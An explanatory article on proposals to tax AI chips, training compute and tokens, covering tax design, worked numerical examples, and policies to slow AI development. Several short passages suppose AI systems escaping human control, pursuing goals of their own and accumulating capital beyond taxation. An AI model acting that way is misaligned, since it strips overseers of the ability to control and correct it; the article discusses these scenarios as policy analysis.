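# Compute taxes: proposals to levy AI chips and training compute

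## What a compute tax is and where the idea came from

A compute tax is a levy on the hardware or processing power that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. The industry calls this processing power "compute", and it can be measured in chips, hours of chip time or arithmetic operations. The chips, known as accelerators or GPUs, specialise in the parallel arithmetic that AI needs, and most of them are in large data centres. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, define a compute tax as a tax on computational resources or on the ownership of computing hardware. Other writers use the term more loosely. *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that opposes the idea, assumes that the tax would be charged on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, which would make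 it a tax on what the chips produce.

Supporters want a compute tax to raise public revenue, redistribute the gains from AI, or slow AI development, and many want all three. According to Business Report's *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article, supporters hope one tax can offset job losses, slow automation and bring in public money.

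Yet each aim calls for a different tax base (the quantity or value on which a government calculates the tax) and a different rate, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) explains. To discourage an activity, a government needs a base that is closely tied to it and that taxpayers can reduce, or the tax won't change their behavior. The rate should match the harm. To redistribute gains, the government should tax them where they end up, which may be in profits rather than compute. If it only wants to raise money, for example to fund AI regulators, it should set the rate no higher than necessary, because a higher rate would distort firms' decisions for no purpose. A rate that succeeds in discouraging an activity also reduces the revenue from taxing it.

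### From robots to data centres

The compute tax descends from the robot tax, a tax on machines that replace workers or on the firms that use them. The best-known advocate of the robot tax is Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who made the case in an interview with the journalist Kevin Delaney (*Bill Gates*, Delaney 2017). A factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income tax and social security tax, Gates said, and if a robot takes over the job, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level". He gave no rate or mechanism, but his case already combined revenue, redistribution and delay. He wanted the labour and money to go to care for the elderly, smaller school classes and help for children with special needs, and he was willing to see automation slow down somewhat while governments worked out which communities needed support.

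The proposal did not get far. The European Parliament voted down a tax on robot owners that same month. Later in the year, South Korea passed what newspapers called the first robot tax, but it only reduced a tax break for investment in automation. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called Gates's plan "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans of New York University warned that a tax on robots means less hiring and slower wage growth where robots complement workers, as Pringle (2026) recalls in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*. Robots are also hard to define. The Tax Policy Center's *Would Bill Gates's proposed robot tax help workers?* gives the washing machine as a hard case, since it put launderers out of work and helped millions of women into paid jobs.

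The fiscal worry behind the robot tax remains. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. An employer who hires someone pays payroll tax on the wages, while an employer who buys a machine can usually deduct its cost straight away. If machines take over much of the work, the government loses revenue just as more people need support.

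Korinek and Lockwood put a ceiling on what a labour tax can raise, in a formula that Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) reproduce in *Position*. Let α be capital's share of national income, and let ε measure how strongly the taxable labour base shrinks as the tax rises. The most that a labour tax can bring in, as a share of GDP, is then

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

If ε is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the ceiling at any tax rate is about 46% of GDP when capital's share of income is 40%, and under 10% when that share is 90%.

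The economy may not be heading there. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, puts labour's share of US income at about 57% and calculates that it would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell. Over the past 73 years, the share has fallen by about 0.1% a year. That seems a fair reading of the past, but it is weaker evidence about a future in which machines could do most jobs. Korinek and Lockwood have that future in mind, though they don't treat it as certain either.

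The technology changed after 2017. A language model that drafts contracts is software, so a firm can copy it at almost no cost, and the firm that uses it may own nothing that a tax inspector could examine. But every copy has to run on chips somewhere. Pringle reports that in an August 2026 essay, Gates proposed taxing AI tokens as well as robots, while taking care not to slow uses that make medicine and education cheaper. Irwin and colleagues compare the older robot taxes with newer candidates. They rate a levy on automation low for auditability, because someone has to establish what counts as automation, and rate a tax on arithmetic operations high. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they show why people looking for a tax base turned to data centres.

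### Why compute attracts tax designers

The standard account of what makes compute governable predates most of the tax debate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares data, algorithms and compute as technical inputs to AI. Anyone can copy data and algorithms once they are public, but chips are physical objects, and nobody else can use a chip's capacity while one company is using it.

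The paper identifies four properties of compute that would also help a government collect a tax on it. Compute is detectable because training and running an advanced model typically takes tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that draw a great deal of power. The paper cites an estimate of only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023. Compute is quantifiable, most simply because "chips can be counted", and each chip has a known speed and memory. It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can cut a user off, which gives a government some leverage over a user who does not pay. Finally, a few firms control the supply. When the paper was written, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC relied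 on. Collecting a tax from a handful of companies is much easier than collecting it from every office that uses a chatbot.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that the market shares might change, and that a single copy of a trained model can run on relatively little hardware, which makes small deployments hard to find. They also distinguished measuring hardware from measuring training. Chips come with specifications, but methods for adding up the operations in a training run were not yet fully standard in 2024.

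### What a government could tax

A commentary in IPS Journal names energy, chips and compute time as the most practical bases. Ramzanali's catalogue has ten taxes on data centres and cloud providers and two on chips. The main options, in rough order along the supply chain, are these:

| Base | Who pays | Training, use or both | Stock or flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale or import of a chip | Buyer or importer | Both | Stock, charged once |
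| Ownership of chips | Chip owner, usually a cloud or AI company | Both | Stock, charged every year |
| Chip-hours | Whoever rents the time, or the owner for its own use | Both | Flow |
| Operations in a training run | AI developer | Training only | Flow |
| Data-centre electricity | Data-centre operator | Both, along with non-AI computing | Flow |
| Data-centre receipts | Data-centre operator | Both, if an outside customer pays | Flow |

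The last column matters because taxing the stock of hardware and taxing the flow of use give chip owners different incentives. An owner owes a stock tax whether or not the chip is used, and so has a reason to keep it busy. A flow tax costs nothing while the chip sits idle. Someone who wants fewer chips in the world would probably prefer a stock tax, while a flow tax better suits the aim of reducing how much computing existing chips do.

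Most of these tax bases cannot separate training from use, because the same chip can do either. Only a count of training operations isolates training, and a tax authority would depend heavily on the developer's own records to get it. Faivre and Cen point out that a large firm can avoid a tax on data-centre receipts or rented time by building its own data centre, since no sale then takes place. Electricity is easy to measure because utilities already meter it, but a tax on it would fall on data centres that host email as well as those that train language models. All the data-centre taxes give firms a reason to do their computing in another jurisdiction.

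A token tax is a charge on the output or use of AI models, measured in tokens. It applies later in the supply chain than a tax on any base in the table, when a customer buys the service. Faivre and Cen note that it leaves most of the work of training untaxed.

### Rates, with an illustrative example

A government can charge a fixed sum per unit (per chip, per hour, per kilowatt-hour) or a percentage of the price. A fixed sum per chip adds proportionally less to the price of the most powerful chips than to that of cheap ones, so buyers would shift towards fewer and better chips. A percentage tax needs a price to apply to, and a company that runs its own chips charges itself no rent, so Faivre and Cen conclude that a tax on internal use only makes sense per unit.

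This example uses invented but plausible numbers to compare a tax on the stock with a tax on the flow. Suppose an AI chip costs $40,000 and the government taxes its sale at 25%, the same rate as the tariff on advanced chips that President Trump ordered in January 2026, according to Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026). The tax is $10,000. If the chip lasts four years and works 70% of the time, it runs for about 24,500 hours, so the tax comes to about $0.41 per hour of use. If the government instead takes 10% of the rent, and the chip rents for $3 an hour, the tax is $0.30 an hour, or about $7,350 over the chip's life.

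So a 25% tax on the chip is heavier than a 10% tax on its use, though by less than the headline rates suggest. The comparison also depends on the chip's price, how much it is used, and what it rents for. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) values Nvidia's H100 chip at $30,000, which lowers the sales tax to about $0.31 an hour, almost the same as the tax on rent. If the $40,000 chip works only 35% of the time, the sales tax doubles to about $0.82 for each hour of use, while the tax on rent stays at $0.30. A tax on the stock also leaves more of the risk with the owner, because if better chips come out and the rent halves, the tax on rent halves too, but the owner has already paid the $10,000 sales tax.

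Bornstein and Bedi mention a proposal to tax data centres $0.052 per kilowatt-hour to curb emissions and air pollution. The tax on a chip that draws one kilowatt, including cooling, would be about five cents an hour.

### Who bears the tax

The company that pays the tax to the government may not bear its full cost. In the example, the chip's owner could try to pass on the whole tax by raising the rent from $3 to $3.41, or the chip maker could cut its price to keep the sale. Economists call the way the burden is finally divided the incidence of the tax, and it depends on which side can more easily do without the deal.

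In the short run, chip supply is hard to expand. If sellers had no untaxed market to turn to, they would have to absorb much of the tax, because buyers already pay about as much as the scarce chips are worth to them. The government would collect revenue, but the same number of chips would be sold and AI would barely slow down. With a tariff in one country, buyers at home probably bear more of the tax, because the chipmaker can sell to untaxed customers abroad. That would help if the tax is meant to slow AI, since Faivre and Cen observe that a corrective tax can work through higher prices, which reduce demand.

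For taxes on investment, economists also ask what kind of profit is taxed. The normal return is what an investor needs to invest at all, given the risk. Anything above that is rent. If a data centre has to earn 10% a year before anyone will build it and in fact earns 30%, the extra 20 points are rent, and a government could in theory take them without losing the data centre. A tax that cuts into the 10% stops some data centres from being built. This is Korinek and Lockwood's main objection to compute taxes as a source of revenue, since the levy on a chip is the same whether its owner is very profitable or barely breaking even. They treat chip makers separately. If those firms earn monopoly rents, taxing the rents would be an efficient way to raise money. In practice it is hard to tell rent from the reward for a risky bet that succeeded. A windfall clause, an advance commitment by an AI company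 to share profits above a very high threshold, targets exceptional profits by contract instead of by tax.

None of this settles what the rate should be if the aim is to slow AI. A Pigouvian tax is set equal to the harm that an activity does to other people, so that whoever causes the harm takes it into account. It is named after the economist Arthur Pigou, who set out the reasoning in 1920 with factory smoke among his examples. If an hour of chip time did $0.41 of damage to outsiders, the 25% tax in the example would be exactly right. One can at least try to estimate the harm from power use and emissions. The risk that a future AI system causes a catastrophe has no known dollar value, and the harm must vary enormously from one chip-hour to the next. A tax on chips charges the same for an hour of weather forecasting as for an hour of training the most capable model in the world.

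## Proposals to slow AI by taxing chips and training, 2022 to 2026

### How much time a chip tax buys

In December 2022, commenters on *Updating my AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong about when AI might transform the economy, discussed taxing GPUs. One expected such a tax to have "a pretty straightforward effect on prolonging timelines". Another pointed out that effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) was doubling more than once a year, so even a worldwide 100% surtax on GPUs and other AI chips would delay transformative AI by "only months". When someone asked what tax rate would cause even a one-year delay, a supporter of limits on GPUs wasn't sure.

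A short calculation answers most of this. Suppose effective compute grows by a factor g every year, companies spend the same number of dollars with the tax as without it, and sellers pass the whole tax on to buyers. A tax at rate t then divides the compute that companies can buy by 1 + t. They still reach every level of compute, but later, and the delay is the time that growth needs to make up the lost factor:

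delay in years = ln(1 + t) / ln(g)

| Tax rate | Delay if effective compute doubles yearly (g = 2) | Delay if it quadruples yearly (g = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 months | 2 months |
| 100% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 300% | 24 months | 12 months |
| 9,900% | 80 months | 40 months |

So the sceptic's arithmetic was right, although another commenter replied that a delay of a few months would still be quite helpful. A full year's delay requires a 100% tax if annual growth is twofold and a 300% tax if it is fourfold. The last row corresponds to a 99% cut in compute. The supporter of GPU limits saw a better than 10% chance of a cut of more than 99% through controls on making and using GPUs.

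The table treats chips as the whole cost of compute. If chips are only 60% of the cost and power and buildings are the rest, a 100% chip tax raises the total by 60%, and the delay at fourfold growth falls from six months to four. The delay is shorter still if chip makers absorb part of the tax. The surtax in the exchange was global, and a national one would push some computing abroad.

The most doubtful assumption is that spending stays constant. If a 1% rise in price cuts the amount of compute companies buy by ε%, the delay becomes ε × ln(1 + t) / ln(g), and constant spending means ε = 1. Companies that fear falling behind a rival might raise more money to keep buying, and if ε were 0.5, the six-month delay would shrink to three months. If the tax instead makes many projects not worth doing, ε could be 2, and the delay would grow to twelve months. It's hard to say which value is closer to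 the truth, and the answer may change with investors' mood.

A constant tax also shifts the growth curve only once, after which effective compute grows as fast as before. To hold growth to 2x a year when it would otherwise be 4x, the factor 1 + t has to double every year, which means a tax of 100% in the first year, 300% in the second, 700% in the third and more than 100,000% by the tenth. This may be too pessimistic, because companies need hardware to test new algorithms, as a commenter noted, and a tax that leaves them with less hardware should slow algorithmic progress too. In that case the growth rate g falls, and the delay keeps growing for as long as the tax lasts.

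More recent modelling gives delays of about the same size. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between an AI that automates software engineering for machine learning and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab's installed compute doubles every six months, and at full speed the lab spends half of it on research into more capable models. At that speed, the period lasts 18 months. Halving the research share extends it to 22.1 months, a delay of about four months, compared with six from the formula above. The two results are consistent because the delay in Gan's equations approaches six months over a longer period, and here the period ends before the lab has fallen that far behind.

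### Taxing training instead of chips

In a 2023 entry for an AI governance hackathon, Joshua Sammet and William Wale proposed a "data tax" designed to spare harmless computing and fall almost entirely on large general-purpose models. The tax would equal the number of parameters in the model (the values adjusted during training), times the bytes of training data, times a rate that depends on the type of data, minus an allowance that exempts small projects. A company that trains an existing model further would pay the difference between the tax on the updated model and the tax on the previous version, so it couldn't avoid the tax by splitting one large training run into many small ones.

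The example given for the data tax starts from a tax of $1 billion on ChatGPT, assuming 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text. At the same rate and with no allowance, the tax on a model that detects skin cancer from images, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of data, would be 73 cents. The gap is so wide because the tax multiplies the number of parameters by the amount of data, and both are much larger for language models. That product is also roughly proportional to the number of operations in a training run, so the data tax is close to a tax on training compute.

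The tax in this example would also depend heavily on what counts as training data. Faivre and Cen put the training data of GPT-3, the model behind those figures, at about 240 billion unique tokens, or roughly one terabyte of text. The 45 terabytes are probably the raw data before filtering. If the tax office counted only the filtered text, the bill would drop from $1 billion to about $21 million.

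James Lester objected that risk from advanced AI doesn't add up the way harm from carbon emissions does. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one, so a carbon tax can charge each for their own share. But the first company to train a model at a new level of capability pushes the whole field forward, and companies that later train similar or weaker models add less danger. Lester suggested a levy only on models near or above the state of the art, for instance those with at least 30% as many parameters as the leading model. He doubted that a tax was the right tool, though, because Pigouvian taxes suit billions of scattered polluters, while probably fewer than five companies had a realistic chance of building human-level AI first. An international body could simply require each of them to ask permission.

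Lester's point seems right for dangers that come from advancing the frontier. It is weaker for misuse, because a second-place company that releases its model for anyone to download could do more harm than a leader that keeps its model private. Either way, a flat charge on operations would be poorly targeted, since two training runs of the same size can carry very different risks.

Soon after the release of GPT-4, Brian Slesinsky proposed a tax on each call that a program makes to a language model, which raised the question of whether a tax could restrain a dangerous AI at all. The economist Tyler Cowen shared the idea on his blog. Zvi Mowshowitz, a longtime AI commentator, replied that Cowen had dropped his usual objections to AI regulation, such as the fear of losing to China, even though they applied more strongly to this tax. An AI that has escaped human control would not pay the tax,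 and a tax authority works far too slowly to stop one. The tax would be hard to collect from a company that runs its own model on its own machines. A fixed charge per call would also encourage developers to pack more work into each call and train the most powerful model possible, so that each call is worth the tax.

Mowshowitz preferred a tax on training runs that rises faster than their size. Large training runs are easier to detect, and anyone who finds a model in use can ask whether its developer paid the tax. He also saw a use for taxing GPUs, because collecting the tax would create a record of where the chips are. Both taxes would apply before a dangerous model exists, while there is still a company that can adjust its spending in response.

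### Whether dearer compute makes AI safer

Slowing AI is usually a means to making it safer, and higher compute prices might not do that. Companies use compute for safety research as well, and a tax on chips makes that more expensive too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of this problem. Several companies compete for a prize. Each buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance and safety. Performance p and safety s follow

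p = B × (performance compute)^β

s = A × (safety compute)^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive a company is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The important parameter is θ, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. A company's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. In the main version, s is the odds that the company does not cause a disaster, and a disaster caused by any company harms all of them.

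When the companies are identical, a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β. If a company doubles its compute and divides it between safety and performance in the same proportions, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). When θ > α/β, the exponent is negative, so the company becomes less safe as it grows because the gain in performance outweighs the gain in safety work. A higher price leads companies to use less compute, which makes them safer in this case.

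If α = β = 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. Suppose a tax halves the compute of a company that has an 80% chance of not causing a disaster. That chance rises to about 85% if θ is 2 and falls to about 77% if θ is 0.5. (These figures hold the division of compute fixed, whereas companies in the model choose it again after the tax.) Jensen and colleagues could not prove their claims in general, so they checked them by computer across many parameter values. There is little evidence on the real value of θ. Many safety researchers would guess that it is high, since more capable systems are harder to check, but customers' refusal to buy unsafe products, such as unsafe self-driving cars, is a reason to think it is lower.

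If one company gets compute cheaply enough, its rivals cannot keep up, and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A modest price advantage can reduce safety, because the company slightly behind cuts corners to catch up. Exempting one leading company from a compute tax would give it such an advantage, so the tax could be less safe than no tax. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising, and that a discount for companies that pass a safety audit would probably do much better.

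The model leaves out time, though. Its companies choose once, so nobody learns during a delay. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up month by month, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. If all labs cut research from 50% to 7.7% of their compute, they take 12 months longer and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 47%. Gan took the 75% as an input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the change matters more than the numbers. When Gan removes the learning, slowing down makes things worse, because delay only adds months of exposure to dangerous systems.

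If spending stayed constant, a tax on research compute would have to be about 550% to produce a cut that deep. A tax on all chips is a poor way to achieve this because it gives labs no particular reason to move compute from research to customers. But a tax has the advantage over voluntary restraint of applying to every lab in the country. In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

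### A cap with a tax below it

In June 2026, Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* set out the most detailed design so far. It proposed limits on R&D compute, meaning all the compute a company uses to develop AI, including experiments and failed runs. Final training runs account for only about 10% of R&D compute, according to an estimate for one lab in one year, so a limit on training runs alone would leave most of the work on better algorithms untouched.

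Calero combines a hard cap on the R&D compute each company may use in a year with a progressive tax below the cap. The tax starts only above a threshold, so small companies pay nothing, and the rate rises as a company nears the cap. A separate cap on single training runs stops a company from putting its whole allowance into one model. It is also a backstop against cheating, since a huge training run is harder to disguise than thousands of experiments. Companies could earn a higher R&D cap by presenting an approved safety case, a documented argument that they can handle faster progress, which would give them a commercial reason to pay for safety research.

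Measurement is the obvious difficulty. Companies already track their compute closely, and an auditor could check a declared figure by subtracting the compute that serves customers from the total the company owns. But a dishonest lab could report research compute as serving customers, or split itself into several legal entities, each with its own cap. Even an honest lab would find some uses hard to classify, such as generating artificial training data. Calero would count any compute that the company controls and whose output benefits its research. He also concedes that caps on individual companies would hold back the leaders while followers catch up, and that published research would continue to spread.

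He would use both tools because some harms rise smoothly with the amount of compute, while others jump at a threshold. He expects the strain on society from rapid change to rise smoothly, and a tax suits this kind of harm better. It lets the most valuable uses continue while pricing out the rest, and a rate that is somewhat wrong does limited damage. For a harm that jumps at a threshold, such as an AI escaping control, the regulator's aim is to keep compute below a particular amount, which a cap does directly.

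The earlier formula shows how uncertain the effect of a tax is by comparison. To halve the compute that goes into research, a government would need a tax of 100% if ε is 1, 300% if ε is 0.5, and about 41% if ε is 2. A government that guesses ε wrong either fails to slow AI enough or does far more damage to the industry than it intended. A cap fixes the quantity of compute but leaves the cost to industry uncertain. Calero adds an exception to the usual case for taxes. The companies willing to pay most for compute may be the ones using AI to speed up AI research, which could be the riskiest use.

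Theory gives some support to the cap. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator facing a company that knows more about a technology than the regulator does and cares less about its harms, or gains more than its share of the benefits. In the model, nobody can undo the technology once it has spread, and people learn about its dangers both by scaling it up and by waiting. Of all the schemes available to the regulator, including taxes, a hard limit that moves as new evidence arrives gives the best worst-case result. If the company goes slower than the limit, it probably knows something bad about the technology that the regulator does not, and its caution benefits the public too.

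Koh and Sanguanmoo also find that any scheme with this guarantee must let the company reach the limit without a net penalty. This seems to count only partly against Calero's progressive tax, which penalises companies for approaching the cap, because Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has one company and a technology that is either good or bad, while Calero aims the tax at harms that build up gradually. A government that doesn't judge policies by their worst case might also choose a different scheme.

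A tax might pass the US Congress where a cap would not, and this may matter more than theory. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass major tax bills by a simple majority through the budget reconciliation procedure, while most other laws need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

The economist Simon Johnson hopes a tax could slow job losses. To address them, Calero proposes a separate charge on AI use that rises with the model's capability. He is more tentative about this idea, because capability is hard to measure and companies could switch to models they can download and run themselves.

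### Overhang and the weakening brake

While a government restricts AI training, engineers continue to improve chips and algorithms, and the unused potential that builds up is called an overhang. When the restriction ends, companies can train much larger models than before for the same money, and progress is faster for a while than it would have been without the pause. This is Calero's main argument against short pauses, such as the six-month halt to large training runs that the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for after the release of GPT-4. He focuses on how long society spends in what he calls a critical window, when AI is close enough to a dangerous level for researchers to study the danger well but has not yet reached it.

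A constant tax delays growth in compute once, while a rising tax can keep slowing it. Suppose the window covers a sixteenfold rise in effective compute. At fourfold growth a year, the industry crosses it in two years. A constant 100% tax introduced well before the window delays entry by six months, but the crossing still takes two years. If the tax rate rises enough to hold growth to twofold a year, the crossing takes four years. A constant tax lengthens the crossing only if it starts during the window, and then by six months.

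During a long slowdown, the overhang grows, which makes breaking the limit cheaper. More people and countries can then afford to break it, and each stands to gain a bigger jump in capability. Calero thinks the overhang might grow more slowly over several years, because lower demand for chips would also slow their improvement, but he is not confident about this.

A tax handles this pressure better than a fixed cap in one respect. As AI becomes more useful, companies are willing to pay more tax to do more research, so steady progress relieves some of the pressure. But the same tax also slows AI less over time. In the earlier illustrative example, a 25% tax on a $40,000 chip came to about $0.41 per hour of use. If better algorithms double the work a chip can do in an hour each year, the tax on the same amount of work falls to about $0.05 after three years.

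Better algorithms also weaken a cap on operations, since companies can do more with each operation allowed. But a cap on R&D compute slows the search for those algorithms too, and it holds no matter how much companies would pay to exceed it. A tax stays effective only if its rate keeps rising, perhaps every year, against the wishes of some of the richest companies in the world. Calero suggests rates that officials can adjust as evidence comes in, or a schedule that tightens unless they override it.

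By late summer 2026, some of the people most worried about AI were proposing direct limits on compute use rather than taxes. In August, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to pace AI development, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, whose main options do not include a compute tax. One option would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. If companies would otherwise use half their compute to make models more capable, as Gan assumes, this would be a tenfold cut. A tax would need a rate of 900% to match it, assuming constant spending.

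The AI Futures Project expects this fixed-percentage quota to gain most of its extra time while AI capabilities are still fairly low, when the time is worth less. A constant tax has the same weakness. If governments could run it well, the project would prefer a ceiling on risk itself, such as a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe, with independent assessors inside each company to estimate the risk.

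## How economists compared compute taxes with token taxes and the windfall clause

Public-finance economists looked at compute taxes as a way to fund governments if wages became a small part of the economy, rather than as a way to slow AI. Korinek and Lockwood compare the main candidates in their working paper of January 2026. They treat taxes only as a way to raise money, and in a footnote they exclude taxes meant to change behaviour, including any aimed at social harms or existential risk. Their low opinion of compute taxes therefore doesn't settle whether one could usefully slow AI.

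### Why a compute tax is a tax on capital

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In stage 1, AI takes over much of the work and labour's share of income falls, but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so a government can tax their spending. In stage 2, AI systems use a growing share of output, for example to build data centres and power plants, so a tax on human spending covers a shrinking share of the economy. This could happen because AI systems pursue goals of their own, or because a few owners already consume all they want and reinvest the rest.

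Chips are capital, and in stage 1 a tax on capital discourages investment. Suppose someone can spend $100 today, or invest it at 5% a year and spend $265 in 20 years. A 25% consumption tax takes a fifth of the money in both cases, so investing is as worthwhile as before. A 40% tax on the return lowers the annual return to 3%, which leaves the investor with $181, while someone who spends the $100 today pays no tax.

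A consumption tax also falls on existing wealth, because people pay the tax when they spend that wealth. Korinek and Lockwood show that a 25% consumption tax has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% levy on existing wealth. A consumption tax redistributes well in an economy where fortunes matter more than wages. But people evade consumption taxes, and a government may not be able to raise the rate far enough. Some tax on capital then becomes worthwhile even in stage 1, so the working paper calls a compute tax a secondary option.

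Korinek and Lockwood (2026) are harsher in the version for general readers, *The future of tax policy*, where they write that a compute tax "would be like taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Korinek is an unpaid member of the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, an AI company that had no input into the analysis.

### Production efficiency

A compute tax also changes which inputs firms use. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under fairly broad conditions, a government should tax what consumers buy and avoid distorting firms' choice of inputs. Economists call this principle production efficiency.

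Suppose a task costs a firm $90 with AI and $100 with a worker, and these prices reflect the resources each method uses. If a tax raises the AI price to $108, the firm will use the worker instead. Society then spends $10 more than necessary, and the government collects nothing because nobody buys the taxed service. A 10% sales tax on the finished product would have raised about $9 and left the firm using AI.

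The $108 price assumes a 20% tax, which shifts a task from AI to a worker only if AI's cost before tax is between 83% and 100% of the worker's. If AI did the task for $20, the tax would raise $4 and the firm would still use AI. The waste depends on how many tasks fall in that range, and there may be fewer of them as AI gets cheaper.

Someone who wants to slow automation would count the $108 price as a success, since the worker keeps the job. Korinek and Lockwood accept a version of this argument. They cite Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who find that when redistribution is costly, a government may do better to tax technology that replaces workers, because firms then invest more in technology that makes workers productive. In the example, the tax is worth having if every other way of helping the worker would waste more than $10. The argument fails once labour has lost most of its value.

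### Harvesting AI capital in stage 2

For stage 2, Korinek and Lockwood model an AI entity that owns all the capital in the economy. Each year the capital grows, the AI spends part of it on its own purposes, and the government takes a share τ of what remains. The AI reinvests the rest, and people live on the tax. If G is the yearly growth factor after the AI's own spending, capital K changes as follows:

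people's consumption = τ × G × K

next year's capital = (1 − τ) × G × K

The government chooses τ to make people as well off as possible over time. They value consumption by its logarithm, and β is the weight they give to next year's wellbeing relative to this year's. Their lifetime welfare is then

ln(τ) / (1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)² + terms that do not depend on τ

A higher tax raises the first term because people get more of the capital each year, but lowers the second because the capital grows more slowly. The sum is largest at τ = 1 − β, so the best tax rate is 4% when β = 0.96.

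Growth drops out of this result. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people richer later, so they have less reason to wait, and with logarithms the two effects cancel. In a more general version, σ measures how willing people are to postpone consumption, and the best rate is

τ = 1 − β^σ × G^(σ−1)

When σ is 0.5 and G is 1.2, the rate is about 11%. Both the faster growth and the lower σ matter, since at σ = 1 it would still be 4%.

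These rates apply to the whole stock of capital, so they take a much larger share of the year's gain. If the AI starts the year with $100 billion and G is 1.2, a 4% tax takes $4.8 billion, or 24% of the $20 billion gain. The 11% rate takes almost $13 billion, or 63% of the gain.

The model assumes that the AI's own spending does nothing for people and that the government cannot tax that spending. It also assumes that the AI spends the same share of its resources whatever the tax rate and has no other country to move to. A compute tax is relevant because chips would be the AI's main productive asset. Even so, the working paper recommends exempting AI development, the activity that people who want to slow AI would most like to tax.

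Discussing an earlier draft, Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School asks why AI systems far beyond human control would let anyone tax them (*Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, 2025). This seems the most serious problem with the stage 2 result, which assumes a government strong enough to collect. If humans are still in charge, Weinzierl is less worried than Korinek and Lockwood about taxing capital, because output would be so abundant that some lost investment would hardly matter, and because most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits. He thinks they do so partly because people accept an economic system more readily when its biggest winners pay. That is a reason to tax the owners of AI, though a tax on their profits would serve the purpose at least as well as a tax on chips.

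Weinzierl also expects the move to consumption taxes to be fairly easy, since most rich countries already have them. He considers displaced workers the more urgent problem, and doubts that a universal basic income would be enough for them. He would consider subsidising work instead, including meaningful work that is now unpaid.

### Taxing the chip makers' profits

Korinek and Lockwood make an exception for the monopoly rents of chip makers. The standard way to tax rents is a cash-flow tax, which lets a company deduct its whole investment at once but not its interest payments.

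Suppose a chip maker needs a 10% return and the tax rate is 40%. It invests $100 million, and deducting that saves it $40 million in tax. If the project brings in $110 million a year later, the company pays $44 million in tax, which is worth $40 million at the time of the investment. The tax therefore costs the company nothing on a project that earns only the required 10%. If the project brings in $160 million, the company pays $64 million, worth about $58 million at the start, and the government gains about $18 million. For this to work, the government must also share the losses when a project fails, which is hard to arrange.

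Such a tax would probably not slow AI. The same price maximizes a chip maker's profit before and after the tax, so the chip maker has no reason to sell fewer chips.

### Token taxes and the problem of training

In stage 1, Korinek and Lockwood favour a token tax on final users, because it works as a consumption tax. Irwin and colleagues turned the idea into a fuller proposal in March 2026. The AI provider would pay a percentage of what it bills for tokens, and business customers would be exempt.

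Some politicians and executives have suggested similar taxes. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a 3% levy on revenue from model use and admitted that it was against his economic interest, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed a token tax bill in the same month that Gates called for taxing tokens, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, which reproduces part of a newspaper interview with him.

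An advantage of a token tax over a chip tax is that more countries could collect substantial revenue. Most advanced chips are in a few rich countries, which would collect most of the revenue from a chip tax. Under a token tax, Argentina could tax the tokens billed to a user in Argentina wherever the model runs, so a company could not avoid the tax by moving its data centre.

The business exemption preserves production efficiency, but it also means the tax does little to slow automation. In the earlier example, the firm would keep using AI for $90 because it would owe no tax. Faivre and Cen discuss a tax on companies' use of AI that would make replacing workers slightly more expensive but would also bring back the waste that the exemption avoids.

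Enforcement depends on the cloud companies that run models for AI developers, because they can keep independent logs of token use. Irwin and colleagues propose three steps:

1. The cloud company checks the developer's token count without access to the inside of the model.
2. If that fails, the developer pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway has charged oil companies.
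3. If that fails too, auditors get full access to how the model generates its output.

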